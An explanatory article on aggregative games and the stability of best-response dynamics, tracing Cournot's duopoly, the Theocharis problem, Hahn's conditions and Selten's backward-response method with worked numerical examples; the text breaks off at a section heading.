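# Aggregative games and the stability of discrete-time best-response dynamics, from Selten (1970) to later generalisations

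## What an aggregative game is and what it means to iterate best responses

In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends on her own choice and on one summary of everyone's choices, in the basic case their sum. Economists use such games to study markets with a few large firms, voluntary contributions to public goods, and contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize. Reinhard Selten named the class in a 1970 monograph. Its best-known example is Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce.

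A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff. The payoff is a number, such as profit, that depends on what every player chooses. A player's best response is the strategy that gives her the highest payoff given the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest.

This definition leaves open how players would reach an equilibrium. The oldest answer is iteration, in which each player looks at what the others did last, switches to her best response, and repeats the process. If play stops changing, it has reached a Nash equilibrium, but it may instead cycle or swing more and more widely. The question is which features of the game, and which order of moves, make play settle.

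### Payoffs that depend on a total

Let $x_i$ be the strategy of player $i$, a single number, and let $Q = x_1 + \dots + x_n$ be the total over all $n$ players. The game is aggregative if every player's payoff has the form

$$u_i(x_i, Q).$$

The rivals' total is $Q_{-i} = Q - x_i$. Dindoš and Mezzetti (2006), in *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games*, also assume that each player chooses from a closed, bounded interval and that her payoff is smooth and falls as she moves away from her best response in either direction. They point out that every two-player game with one-dimensional strategies is aggregative, because a player can find her rival's strategy by subtracting her own from the total. With one-dimensional strategies, being aggregative is therefore a restriction only when there are three or more players.

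In a Cournot oligopoly a few firms sell the same good and each chooses how much to produce. The price $P(Q)$ depends on total output, and $c_i$ is the firm's cost:

$$u_i = P(Q)\,x_i - c_i(x_i).$$

With a public good, each person pays for her own contribution and benefits from the sum of all contributions:

$$u_i = V_i(Q) - c_i(x_i).$$

Dindoš and Mezzetti use this second form for the private use of a common resource as well. In a contest, players spend money on winning a prize of value $R$, and each wins with a probability equal to her share of the total spending:

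$$u_i = \frac{x_i}{Q}\,R - x_i.$$

If nobody spends anything in the contest, everybody's payoff is zero, but the smallest expenditure by one player would then win her the whole prize. Cornes and Hartley (2005), in *The Geometry of Aggregative Games*, therefore allow payoffs to jump at that point. They also treat contests in which effort has diminishing effect, by redefining each player's strategy as the effect of her spending, so that the other players' choices again matter only through the sum. *Evolving Rules* (2025), which studies players who learn by imitation or by best response, also lists the tragedy of the commons as an aggregative game.

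In a general game with ten players, a best response depends on nine separate strategies, but in an aggregative game player $i$'s best response, $B_i(Q_{-i})$, depends only on the rivals' total, $Q_{-i}$. In the contest above, $B_i(Q_{-i}) = \sqrt{R\,Q_{-i}} - Q_{-i}$ as long as the rivals spend something and no more than $R$. With a prize of 100, a player's best response is to spend 25 when the rivals' total is 25, 16 when it is 64, and nothing when it is 100.

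### How strongly a player responds

Nearly everything about iteration turns on the slope of the best response, $b_i$: the change in player $i$'s best response per unit change in the rivals' total. It comes out of the condition for a maximum. When player $i$ raises $x_i$ by a little, the total rises by the same amount, so her marginal payoff has two parts:

$$D_i(x_i, Q) = \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial Q}.$$

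At a best response inside her interval, $D_i = 0$. Now let the rivals' total rise by one small unit. Her strategy changes by $b_i$ and the total by $1 + b_i$, and $D_i$ has to stay at zero. Let $D_{i,x}$ be the derivative of $D_i$ with respect to her own strategy at a fixed total, and $D_{i,Q}$ its derivative with respect to the total. Then $D_{i,x}\,b_i + D_{i,Q}\,(1 + b_i) = 0$, which gives

$$b_i = -\frac{D_{i,Q}}{D_{i,x} + D_{i,Q}} = \frac{D_{i,x}}{D_{i,x} + D_{i,Q}} - 1.$$

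The denominator is negative at a proper maximum because her marginal payoff falls there as she does more, so $b_i$ has the same sign as $D_{i,Q}$. If a larger total makes her next unit less worthwhile, she does less when her rivals do more, and economists call the actions strategic substitutes. In the opposite case, strategic complements, she does more when they do more.

Outputs in a Cournot market are usually substitutes because extra output from rivals lowers the price and with it the return to producing. Contributions to a public good are substitutes if each further unit of the good is worth less than the last. Cornes and Hartley's example of complements is a search game in which people look for trading partners and the return to each person's effort is proportional to the effort of the others. In some games, actions are complements over one range and substitutes over another. In the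 contest with a prize of 100, the best response rises until the rivals spend 25 and falls after that. Cornes and Hartley find the same pattern in a Cournot market with constant marginal costs when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a one per cent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage.

The second way of writing $b_i$ also gives a lower bound. If $D_{i,x}$ is negative, the fraction is positive and $b_i$ is above $-1$. When rivals add one unit, player $i$ may therefore cut back, but by less than one unit, so the total still rises. For a Cournot firm, $D_{i,x} = P'(Q) - c_i''(x_i)$, where $P'$ is the slope of the price function and $c_i''$ is the rate at which marginal cost changes. This is negative exactly when price minus marginal cost falls as the firm raises its own output. That holds when demand slopes downward, unless marginal cost falls even faster than price,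 which would require strongly increasing returns to scale.

For the public good, the condition is that the cost of contributing grows more than proportionally. With a constant cost per unit, the slope is exactly $-1$, and a contributor withdraws one unit for every unit that others add. Hefti (2014), in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness*, derives the bound for a family of games in which doubling everybody's strategy less than doubles each player's revenue. Contests are included because doubling everybody's strategy leaves revenue unchanged. Dindoš and Mezzetti include the condition behind the bound in their definition of an aggregative game. That seems reasonable for the applications economists care about, but it is an assumption, and later results rely on it heavily.

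### Four ways of moving

A best-response dynamic must specify who moves when, and how far they move towards their best response. Four versions recur in the literature.

In the **simultaneous process** all players switch at once, each to her best response to last period's play:

$$x_i^{t+1} = B_i(Q_{-i}^{t}) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In the **sequential process**, players switch to their best responses one at a time, and each sees the moves already made. They may take turns in a fixed rotation, as in Hefti's analysis, or the next player may be chosen at random. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) discusses the random version for games with finitely many strategies. It cites simulations of games with at least three players and many strategies per player, in which the process seemed to reach an equilibrium in practically every game that had one.

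In the **damped process** everybody moves at once but only a fraction $s$ of the way, with $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^{t} + s\,\big(B_i(Q_{-i}^{t}) - x_i^{t}\big).$$

As the steps become very small and frequent, this becomes the **continuous-time process**, in which each strategy moves towards the current best response at a speed proportional to the gap between them.

All four rules have the same resting points, the Nash equilibria, because under each rule a strategy stays unchanged only if it is already a best response. The rules differ in the path play takes and in whether it reaches an equilibrium.

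The rules are a crude description of behaviour. Dindoš and Mezzetti recall the standard complaint that a player who moves to a best response acts as if her rivals will stay where they are, although she has watched them move every period. The complaint has less force when the iteration is used as a method of computation, and the choice between the versions is then partly practical. *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control* (2014), which deals with very large populations of agents, notes that most convergence results for aggregative games concern players who take turns, while updating all players in parallel is far more convenient when there are many of them. It considers a version of the damped process for parallel updating.

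An equilibrium is locally stable under a given process if play returns to it from all nearby starting points, and globally stable if play returns to it from every starting point. If a game has two equilibria, neither is globally stable, because play that starts at either one stays there. Dindoš and Mezzetti therefore use a weaker property, global convergence, which means that play converges to some equilibrium from every starting point, but not necessarily to the same one.

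### Two firms, step by step

Take two firms without costs, in a market where the price is 12 minus total output. Firm 1 earns $(12 - x_1 - x_2)\,x_1$, which is largest at

$$B_1(x_2) = \frac{12 - x_2}{2},$$

and firm 2 is in the same position. If the rival makes more than 12, the best output is zero. This is the smallest case of the linear market that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, analyse for any number of firms with different costs. In equilibrium each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

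Suppose both firms start at zero and move simultaneously. Each first produces 6, the best response to a rival producing nothing. Each then cuts back to 3, goes up to 4.5, down to 3.75, up to 4.125, and on towards 4. Each firm's deviation from equilibrium halves and changes sign every period, running $-4, 2, -1, 0.5, -0.25$. From $(6, 2)$, play goes to $(5, 3)$ and then to $(4.5, 3.5)$. Total output stays at 8, and the deviations still halve each period, but neither firm overshoots.

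If the firms take turns, the same numbers appear in a different arrangement. Firm 1 moves first, to 6; firm 2 responds with 3; firm 1 then moves to 4.5 and firm 2 to 3.75. After these four moves, two by each firm, the firms are at $(4.5, 3.75)$, whereas four moves of the simultaneous process bring them only to $(3, 3)$. Both processes reach the equilibrium from any starting point, so it is globally stable under either. *Robustness of Dynamics in Games* (2023) studies how far small disturbances to payoffs can push best-response play off course, and it also obtains the same bound for a linear duopoly whether the firms move together or in turn. Markets with three or more firms behave differently, and convergence is less assured.

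### The test for local stability

The halving in this example is an instance of a general test. Let $d_i^t$ be player $i$'s distance from her equilibrium strategy in period $t$. Close to the equilibrium each best response is nearly a straight line with slope $b_i$, so under simultaneous play

$$d_i^{t+1} \approx b_i \sum_{j \neq i} d_j^{t}.$$

Collecting these equations gives a table of numbers, the slope matrix. For three players it is

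$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & b_1 & b_1 \\ b_2 & 0 & b_2 \\ b_3 & b_3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each period multiplies the list of deviations by $M$, and the eigenvalues of $M$ determine whether repeated multiplication shrinks the list. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which multiplying some particular pattern of deviations by $M$ scales every entry by $\lambda$. After ten periods, the pattern has been scaled by $\lambda^{10}$. If $\lambda$ is complex, the pattern also rotates, and the absolute value of $\lambda$ gives the rate of growth or shrinkage. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. If it is below 1, every small deviation dies out and the equilibrium is locally stable under the simultaneous process. If it is above 1, at least one pattern grows.

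In the two-firm market both slopes are $-\tfrac12$. Equal deviations from equilibrium, such as both firms producing too little, have the eigenvalue $-\tfrac12$, so the path from $(0, 0)$ alternates around the equilibrium. Opposite deviations have the eigenvalue $+\tfrac12$, so the path from $(6, 2)$ approaches it steadily. The spectral radius is $\tfrac12$.

Hefti's equivalent test is whether, under some measure of distance, every step near the equilibrium brings play closer to it. He adds that when best responses are curved, play may converge from a thin set of special starting points even if the spectral radius is above 1, though never from a whole neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If the spectral radius is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive and stability depends on the curvature.

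The same eigenvalues can be used to analyse two of the other processes. Damping turns each $\lambda$ into $1 - s + s\lambda$. With steps of one half, the two firms starting from zero go to 3, 3.75 and 3.94, faster than before and without overshooting. From $(6, 2)$ they go only to $(5.5, 2.5)$, slower than before. So damping helps when the process overshoots and slows it otherwise. In continuous time, with all players adjusting at the same speed, the equilibrium is locally stable if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. This is a weaker condition than an absolute value below 1, so an eigenvalue of $-3$ makes the equilibrium unstable under the simultaneous process but not in continuous time. However, Hefti constructs a game in which an equilibrium is stable under simultaneous play but loses its stability in continuous time once the players adjust at different speeds.

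The sequential process needs its own matrix because later movers react to moves made in the same round. The equilibrium of the two-firm market solves the equations $2x_1 + x_2 = 12$ and $x_1 + 2x_2 = 12$. Parallel best responses solve each equation for its own unknown using last round's value of the other, which is the Jacobi method in numerical analysis, while sequential best responses use each new value as soon as it is available, which is the Gauss–Seidel method. *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin--Johnsen Networks* (2026) makes the same connection for a game played over a network. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) finds the same two methods in the derivatives at an equilibrium of a much more complicated game, and uses this to explain why sequential updating converged faster in earlier work.

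For the two firms, a full round of turns multiplies the last mover's deviation by $\tfrac14$, the square of the simultaneous rate. But taking turns is not always an advantage. Hefti cites constructions by the game theorist Hervé Moulin in which an equilibrium is stable when players take turns and unstable when they move together, and others in which the reverse is true.

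## 1838 to 1960: Cournot's process converges with two firms and fails with four

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), Cournot imagined two proprietors who each own a spring, sell water of the same quality in one market, and have no costs. Each chooses his best response, the quantity that brings in the largest income given what the other sells. In the sequential process, proprietor 1 starts with an arbitrary quantity, proprietor 2 chooses the best response to it, proprietor 1 then chooses the best response to that, and so on. Cournot drew the two best responses as falling curves, with the successive moves as steps between them leading to the point where the curves cross. He concluded that if either proprietor left this equilibrium by mistake, "a series of reactions, constantly declining in amplitude" would restore it.

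The steps shrink only if the curves cross the right way round, and Cournot tried to prove that they do by looking at where they meet the axes. Proprietor 1 stops selling only when proprietor 2 sells so much that the price is zero. If proprietor 1 sells nothing, proprietor 2's best response is the output of a monopolist. The first quantity is larger, because a monopolist would never push the price down to zero. The quantities are 12 and 6 in the market of the previous section, where the price is 12 minus total output. This fixes the order of the curves at the axes, but it proves that they cross the right way round only if they cross just once. If they crossed three times, the middle equilibrium would be unstable.

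Cournot used the same reasoning to explain why the proprietors do not share the monopoly income. In the example, they would each sell 3 units and earn 18. But if firm 1 sells 3, firm 2 can earn 20.25 by selling 4.5. Firm 1 then responds with 3.75, and further responses take both firms to 4 units and an income of 16, less than each would earn by sharing. Cournot thought only a formal contract could sustain the sharing agreement.

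He also worked out the equilibrium for any number of identical producers and found that the price falls towards zero as their number grows. In the example, $n$ firms each produce $12/(n+1)$, which is also the price. But he gave the stability argument only for two producers.

### Adding firms to the linear market

Theocharis studied the case of more than two firms in a short note in 1960, assuming linear demand, constant marginal costs and simultaneous moves by all firms. Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz (2008), in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, point out that Tord Palander had published a more general form of the argument in Swedish in 1939 and had presented most of it at a conference in 1936. Economists still call the result the Theocharis problem.

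Let the price be $a - Q$, with output measured in units that each lower the price by 1, and let firm $i$ have a constant marginal cost $c_i$. Its profit is $(a - c_i - Q_{-i} - x_i)\,x_i$, which is largest at

$$B_i(Q_{-i}) = \frac{a - c_i - Q_{-i}}{2}.$$

Every firm's best response therefore has the slope $-\tfrac12$, whatever its costs, as long as it produces something. Let $e_i$ be firm $i$'s deviation from its equilibrium output and $E$ the sum of all the deviations. Under simultaneous play,

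$$e_i^{t+1} = -\tfrac12\,(E^t - e_i^t).$$

Adding this up over all $n$ firms gives the deviation of total output, and subtracting firm $j$'s equation from firm $i$'s gives the difference between the two firms:

$$E^{t+1} = -\frac{n-1}{2}\,E^t, \qquad e_i^{t+1} - e_j^{t+1} = \tfrac12\,(e_i^t - e_j^t).$$

The slope matrix thus has the eigenvalue $-(n-1)/2$ once, for total output, and the eigenvalue $\tfrac12$ $n-1$ times, for differences between firms. These differences halve every period however many firms there are, so any instability comes from the total. When output is too low, each firm tries to fill half of the gap its rivals leave, without allowing for the others doing the same. The total's eigenvalue is $-\tfrac12$ with two firms, $-1$ with three and $-1.5$ with four.

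When three firms without costs compete in the market with a price of $12 - Q$, each produces 3 in equilibrium. If all three start at zero, each responds with 6. Each then faces a rivals' total of 12 and responds with zero, so play alternates between $(0,0,0)$ and $(6,6,6)$ forever. If they start at $(4,4,4)$, play alternates between $(4,4,4)$ and $(2,2,2)$. The size of the oscillation stays constant and depends on where play starts.

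With four firms, the equilibrium output is 2.4 each. Suppose all four start at 2.5. Over the next four periods, each firm produces 2.25, 2.625, 2.0625 and 2.906. The deviations from equilibrium, including the first, are $0.1, -0.15, 0.225, -0.3375$ and $0.506$, each $-1.5$ times the one before. After eight periods, every firm produces 4.96.

At that point the rivals' total is 14.9, and the formula would give a negative output, so each firm produces zero. In the next period, each firm responds to its rivals' zero output by producing the monopoly output of 6, and then all four drop back to zero. The bound at zero stops the oscillation from growing, but play stays in this two-period cycle instead of returning to the equilibrium. Each time the firms produce 6, each expects a price of 6 and a profit of 36. But together they bring 24 units to a market that takes at most 12, so the price is zero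 and they earn nothing.

Palander and Theocharis studied only play near the equilibrium, so neither followed it this far. Cánovas and colleagues included the bound in the model and proved that, with five or more firms and equal costs, the cycle between zero and the monopoly output attracts play from almost every starting point. The exceptions are starting points where total output already equals its equilibrium level. Four firms starting at $(3.4, 2.4, 2.4, 1.4)$ also converge to equilibrium, because their deviations from it sum to zero and halve every period, but firms would have to coordinate to start there. For four firms, their theorem requires total output to reach 18 at some point in this example, and on the path above it reaches 19.9.

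With unequal costs, the bound can also help play settle. In one of their examples, the price is $1 - Q$, three firms have a marginal cost of 0.8 and the fourth has a marginal cost of 0.2. If all four start at zero output, the three expensive firms soon leave the market and the fourth settles at its monopoly output of 0.4. A firm held at zero does not respond to small changes in its rivals' output, so it stops contributing to the instability. If the three firms' cost is 0.5 instead, play from zero approaches a cycle between $(0,0,0,0.1)$ and $(0.2,0.2,0.2,0.4)$, in which the expensive firms produce only every other period.

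### Rising costs and smaller steps

Several replies to Theocharis appeared within two years. Franklin Fisher (1961) kept discrete periods but changed the cost function and the size of each adjustment. According to *Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly* (Matsumoto and Szidarovszky, 2014), he found that rising marginal cost or a small enough adjustment coefficient can make the equilibrium stable.

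The linear market shows how much of either is necessary. Let marginal cost rise by $d$ with each unit a firm produces. The best response becomes

$$B_i(Q_{-i}) = \frac{a - c_i - Q_{-i}}{2 + d},$$

with slope $-1/(2+d)$. The total's eigenvalue is now $-(n-1)/(2+d)$, and the equilibrium is stable under the simultaneous process if

$$n < 3 + d.$$

A firm whose costs rise steeply responds less to its rivals, so the industry overshoots less. With $d = 2$, four firms converge, and their total output's distance from equilibrium shrinks by a quarter each period. Five firms with the same costs oscillate without end, and six diverge.

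The other remedy is the damped process, which turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $1 - s + s\lambda$ when firms move a fraction $s$ of the way. With constant marginal costs the total's eigenvalue becomes $1 - s(n+1)/2$, which stays above $-1$ if

$$s < \frac{4}{n+1}.$$

Four firms converge if $s$ is below 0.8. If they start at 2.5 each and move 0.4 of the way to the best response of 2.25, they reach the equilibrium output of 2.4 in one step. If they move 0.9 of the way, their deviation from equilibrium grows by a quarter every period.

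| Firms | Eigenvalue of the total, constant marginal cost and full steps | Rise in marginal cost needed with full steps | Step needed with constant marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | none | any |
| 3 | −1 | above 0 | below 1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | above 1 | below 0.8 |
| 6 | −2.5 | above 3 | below 0.57 |
| 10 | −4.5 | above 7 | below 0.36 |

Both remedies have to become stronger as firms are added. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012), in *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets*, quote Fisher's remark that "the tendency to instability does rise with the number of sellers" and add that they are not sure what it means. In discrete time, it means that for any fixed rise in marginal cost and any fixed step, the process diverges once there are enough firms.

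Firms also respond less to their rivals if their products differ. Matsumoto and Szidarovszky study a market in which a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's price by $\gamma$ times as much as the firm's own extra unit does, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If marginal costs are constant, the best-response slope is $-\gamma/2$ and the simultaneous process is stable for $n < 1 + 2/\gamma$. It therefore always converges with three firms, and converges with four if $\gamma$ is below two thirds.

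### Continuous adjustment and Hahn's conditions

McManus and Quandt (1961) objected to the discrete periods. Villanova and colleagues report that McManus and Quandt used the continuous-time process instead and found the classical model stable for any number of firms and any speeds of adjustment. If every firm has a speed of 1, total output's deviation from equilibrium shrinks at the rate $(n+1)/2$. Adding firms therefore makes total output return faster, the opposite of what happens under the simultaneous process. Each firm sees the others' changes before it has moved far, so the firms don't overshoot together.

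Different speeds require a separate argument, for which a function used by Chuman (2008), in *Stability and Instability of the Cournot Equilibrium*, is convenient. Let $g_i$ be the gap between firm $i$'s best response and its output, and $k_i$ its speed. Firm $i$'s gap closes as it moves, at the rate $k_i g_i$, and also changes by minus one half of its rivals' combined movement. Consider the weighted sum of squared gaps

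$$W = \tfrac12 \sum_i k_i g_i^2.$$

In the linear market with constant marginal costs and all firms producing, its rate of change is

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\tfrac12 \sum_i (k_i g_i)^2 - \tfrac12 \Big(\sum_i k_i g_i\Big)^2.$$

This is negative until every gap has closed, whatever the speeds and however many firms there are.

Frank Hahn (1962) extended the continuous-time result to general demand and cost functions. He used two conditions, which must hold for every firm:

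$$P'(Q) + x_i P''(Q) < 0, \qquad P'(Q) - c_i''(x_i) < 0.$$

The first means that a firm's marginal revenue falls when its rivals produce more, so outputs are strategic substitutes and the slope $b_i$ is negative. The second is the previous section's condition on costs, which keeps $b_i$ above $-1$.

These slopes guarantee local stability for any number of firms, and the proof is short because only the total links the firms. Near the equilibrium, a pattern of deviations that grows at the rate $\lambda$ must satisfy $\lambda e_i = k_i\,(b_i E - (1 + b_i)\,e_i)$ for every firm. If $E$ is zero, then $\lambda = -k_i(1+b_i)$ for some firm, which is negative. If $E$ is not zero, solving for each $e_i$, adding up and dividing by $E$ gives

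$$1 = \sum_i \frac{k_i b_i}{\lambda + k_i(1 + b_i)}.$$

If $\lambda$ were zero or positive, every denominator would be positive and every numerator negative, so the sum could not equal 1. The sum also cannot equal 1 for a complex $\lambda$ whose real part is not negative, because the sum then has a negative real part. Every $\lambda$ therefore has a negative real part, so all deviations die out.

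Global stability is harder to prove. *The stability of the Cournot oligopoly model* (1985), by al-Nowaihi and Levine, corrects an error of Hahn's and completes his results, according to a review of the paper. Kōji Okuguchi had shown in 1964 that adjustment need not be proportional to the gap, provided that each firm always moves towards its best response.

Later accounts often mention only Hahn's second condition. Villanova and colleagues, for example, call it sufficient for the stability of a unique equilibrium. Chuman shows that it doesn't guarantee stability by itself. With identical firms and continuous adjustment, the slope must lie between $-1$ and $1/(n-1)$, and the second condition ensures only the lower limit. Below $-1$, differences between the firms grow and one firm drives down the others' output. Above $1/(n-1)$, if every firm produces one more unit, each then wants to add more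 than one unit. Hahn's first condition rules out this second kind of instability, which Seade (1977), in *The Stability of Cournot Revisited*, described as "boom or collapse for the whole industry" because all outputs eventually deviate in the same direction.

Hahn's theorem is consistent with Theocharis's result because it concerns a different adjustment rule. With linear demand and constant marginal costs, both of Hahn's expressions equal $-1$ for any number of firms, so his conditions hold in the same market where four firms diverge under the simultaneous process. Which rule describes a market better depends on how far firms move before they learn what their rivals have done. Farmers who plant once a year are closer to Theocharis's case than sellers who can revise their output daily. The general slope conditions for the simultaneous process came later.

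### When each new firm is smaller

The result was awkward for economists, who wanted to treat perfect competition, in which no firm can influence the price, as the limit of Cournot's equilibrium as the number of firms grows. If the equilibrium becomes unstable as firms are added, it is unclear why a market should ever be near that limit.

Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, argues that the comparison between few and many firms had been set up wrongly. A firm with constant marginal cost has no natural size, so adding such firms means adding competitors that could each supply the whole market. The comparison of interest is between a few large firms and many small ones. In Puu's model, an industry with total capacity $U$ therefore consists of $n$ identical firms with capacity $u = U/n$ each. A firm that produces $x$ has the cost

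$$\frac{c\,u^2}{u - x}.$$

The cost is $cu$ at zero output, which Puu treats as a fixed cost. Marginal cost rises from $c$ without limit as output approaches capacity. Consumers spend a constant sum $R$ on the good, so the price is $R/Q$.

Without capacity limits, Cournot's process also fails under this demand when there are too many firms. A firm's revenue is $R$ times its share of total output, as in the contest of the previous section. With constant marginal cost, the eigenvalue for total output is $-(n-2)/2$, so four firms are the borderline case and the process diverges with five or more.

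With capacity limits, Puu finds that the equilibrium can lose stability only if the industry's total fixed cost, $cU$, is above $\tfrac43 R$. But the firms make a profit in equilibrium only if $cU$ is below $nR/(2n-1)$, which is $\tfrac23 R$ for two firms and falls towards $\tfrac12 R$ as $n$ grows. An equilibrium in which the firms earn profits is therefore locally stable under the simultaneous process, however many firms there are. As $n$ grows, each firm's slope goes to zero, and at the limit of profitability, $cU = \tfrac12 R$, the total's eigenvalue approaches $-\tfrac12$, the same value as in Cournot's duopoly with linear demand.

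So instability need not follow when firms are added. It still can, though, because shrinking the firms works only if it makes their marginal costs steep enough. Go back to the linear market and split an industry whose marginal cost rises by $m$ per unit of total output into $n$ equal firms. Each firm then reaches any given marginal cost at $1/n$ of the industry's output, so its own marginal cost rises by $d = mn$ per unit. The stability condition $n < 3 + d$ becomes

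$$n\,(1 - m) < 3.$$

If $m$ is at least 1, the industry's marginal cost rises at least as fast as the price falls, and the equilibrium is stable for any number of firms. If $m$ is one half, the process converges with five firms, oscillates with six and diverges with seven, even though dividing the industry among more firms makes each one smaller.

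## 1970: Selten reduces the game to one equation in the total

Cournot, Theocharis and Hahn followed firms from one move to the next. Selten (1970), in *Preispolitik der Mehrproduktenunternehmung in der statischen Theorie*, solved for the equilibrium directly. He treated the total $Q$ as the unknown, worked out what each player would do in an equilibrium with that total, and looked for a value of $Q$ equal to the sum of these strategies. This reduces a game with a hundred players to one equation in one unknown.

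The title means "pricing policy of the multi-product firm in static theory", a subject economists have since studied with aggregative games. The book was Selten's habilitation thesis, which qualifies German academics to lecture independently. In *Biographical*, an essay written for his Nobel Prize, Selten recalls finishing it shortly before a visiting year at Berkeley in 1967–68. According to Goethe University Frankfurt, where he qualified in 1968, the book's reviewers counted it among the most important post-war German-language contributions to economic theory.

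Section 9.2 of the book defines the class of aggregative games (*aggregierbar* in German), and section 9.3 proves that a Nash equilibrium exists. Later specialists credit Selten with both steps and with seeing how much the structure simplifies the calculation of an equilibrium. They do not credit him with a result on uniqueness or on best-response dynamics, and the book is limited to "static theory", as its title states, which excludes adjustment over time. The uniqueness and stability theorems for aggregative games came later and build on his method. McManus had already used a related construction for Cournot markets in 1962 and 1964.

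### Working backwards from the total

An ordinary best response starts from the rivals' total. Selten's method starts from the full total, which includes the player's own strategy. Her backward response $R_i(Q)$ is the strategy $x_i$ that is a best response to the rest of that total:

$$x_i = B_i(Q - x_i).$$

In the market with a price of $12 - Q$ and no costs, a firm's marginal profit is $12 - Q - x_i$, and setting it to zero gives $R_i(Q) = 12 - Q$. If total output is 9, each firm must be producing 3, because its rivals then produce 6 and the best response to 6 is 3. A total of 9 is an equilibrium only if the firms' outputs add up to 9, which requires exactly three firms.

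In general, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Solve each player's first-order condition $D_i(x_i, Q) = 0$ for her strategy, which gives $x_i = R_i(Q)$.
2. Add up the backward responses and find the total that satisfies $Q = \sum_i R_i(Q)$.
3. Put this total into each $R_i$ to get the individual strategies.

Suppose three firms in this market have marginal costs of 0, 2 and 4. Their backward responses are $12 - Q$, $10 - Q$ and $8 - Q$, so the equation is $30 - 3Q = Q$ and the total is 7.5. The firms produce 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5.

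If the third firm's marginal cost is 6 instead, the same steps give a total of 7 and an output of $-1$ for that firm. But its backward response is zero at any total above 6, where the price is below its marginal cost. With only the first two firms producing, the equation becomes $22 - 2Q = Q$, so total output is 7.33. The price is then 4.67, which is still below 6, so the third firm stays out.

The reduction also makes it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists. The usual proof for general games applies a fixed-point theorem to the whole list of strategies. Here, if each backward response is continuous, it is enough to show that their sum equals $Q$ for some value of $Q$. When $Q$ is the largest amount any player would choose alone, that player's backward response is all of $Q$, so the sum is at least $Q$. When $Q$ is larger than the players' combined upper limits, the sum must be smaller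 than $Q$. Since the sum is continuous, it must equal $Q$ somewhere in between.

### How many equilibria there can be

The slope of the backward response follows from its definition. Differentiating $R_i = B_i(Q - R_i)$ gives $R_i' = b_i\,(1 - R_i')$, and therefore

$$R_i' = \frac{b_i}{1 + b_i}.$$

A Cournot firm with a best-response slope of $-\tfrac12$ has a backward response with slope $-1$. For strategic complements, the slope of the backward response is positive but always below 1; for instance, a best-response slope of $\tfrac12$ gives a backward-response slope of $\tfrac13$.

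Both the formula and the method require $b_i > -1$. When the rivals' total rises by one unit, the full total rises by $1 + b_i$. If this is always positive, each full total comes from only one rivals' total, so $R_i$ has a single value. Someone who always tops up a public good to exactly 10 units has a slope of $-1$. If the total is 10, she may be contributing anything between 0 and 10, and if the total is 7, no contribution of hers fits. With slopes below $-1$, several rivals' totals can lead to the same full total, so $R_i$ can have several values.

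Suppose now that every $b_i$ is above $-1$ and that

$$\sum_i \frac{b_i}{1 + b_i} < 1$$

at every total. The sum of the backward responses then rises more slowly than $Q$, or falls. Once it has met $Q$ it stays below, so there is at most one equilibrium. It is in fact enough to check the condition at the totals that solve the equation. A continuous curve that crosses the line $Q$ twice from above has to cross it from below in between.

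With strategic substitutes, every term is negative, so the condition holds for any number of players. With complements, the terms can add up to more than 1. For $n$ identical players the condition becomes $b < 1/(n-1)$, so the slope must be below one half with three players and below one tenth with eleven. Chuman found the same upper limit for stability under continuous adjustment.

If the slopes add up to more than 1 at some equilibrium, there are usually at least two others. Just above that equilibrium's total, the backward responses add up to more than $Q$. Because strategies are bounded, their sum must eventually fall below $Q$, which gives another equilibrium at a higher total. The same reasoning gives one at a lower total, unless the first equilibrium is at the bottom of the range.

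### Marginal payoffs that fall in both arguments

In 1994, Luis Corchón turned the method into a general theory of how equilibria change when the game changes. His condition, strong concavity, concerns the marginal payoff $D_i(x_i, Q)$. It must fall when the player's own strategy rises at a fixed total, and also when the total rises at a fixed own strategy:

$$D_{i,x} < 0, \qquad D_{i,Q} < 0.$$

The best-response slope $b_i$ then lies between $-1$ and 0, and every backward response falls as the total rises. For a Cournot firm these are Hahn's two conditions from 1962. Von Mouche and Quartieri remark in *Equilibrium Uniqueness Results for Cournot Oligopolies Revisited* that Hahn introduced the conditions to study stability and assumed that the equilibrium was unique, apparently without noticing that the conditions imply uniqueness.

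They also give a three-line version of Corchón's uniqueness proof. Suppose there are two equilibria, labelled so that the total in the second is at least as large as in the first. Some player $j$ must choose a strictly higher strategy in the second. Since the total is no lower there, her marginal payoff must be strictly lower than in the first. But she could have chosen a higher strategy in the first equilibrium, so her marginal payoff there is zero or negative. She could have chosen a lower strategy in the second, so her marginal payoff there is zero or positive, which contradicts its being strictly lower than in the first.

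This proof needs no fixed-point theorem, and it covers players whose strategies are at an endpoint of their interval. It also does not require any process to converge. For example, four identical Cournot firms in the linear market have a unique equilibrium, even though they diverge under the simultaneous process.

Under strong concavity, adding a player cannot lower the equilibrium total, because her backward response adds to the sum that must equal $Q$. If she is active, the total rises and the other active players do less. When a third firm without costs enters the two-firm market, total output rises from 8 to 9, each incumbent cuts its output from 4 to 3, and each incumbent's profit drops from 16 to 9. A change that affects only one player works the same way. If the third firm in the earlier example lowers its marginal cost from 4 to 0, it raises its output from 0.5 to 3.5, each rival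 produces one unit less, and the total rises by one, to 8.5.

### Using shares of the total

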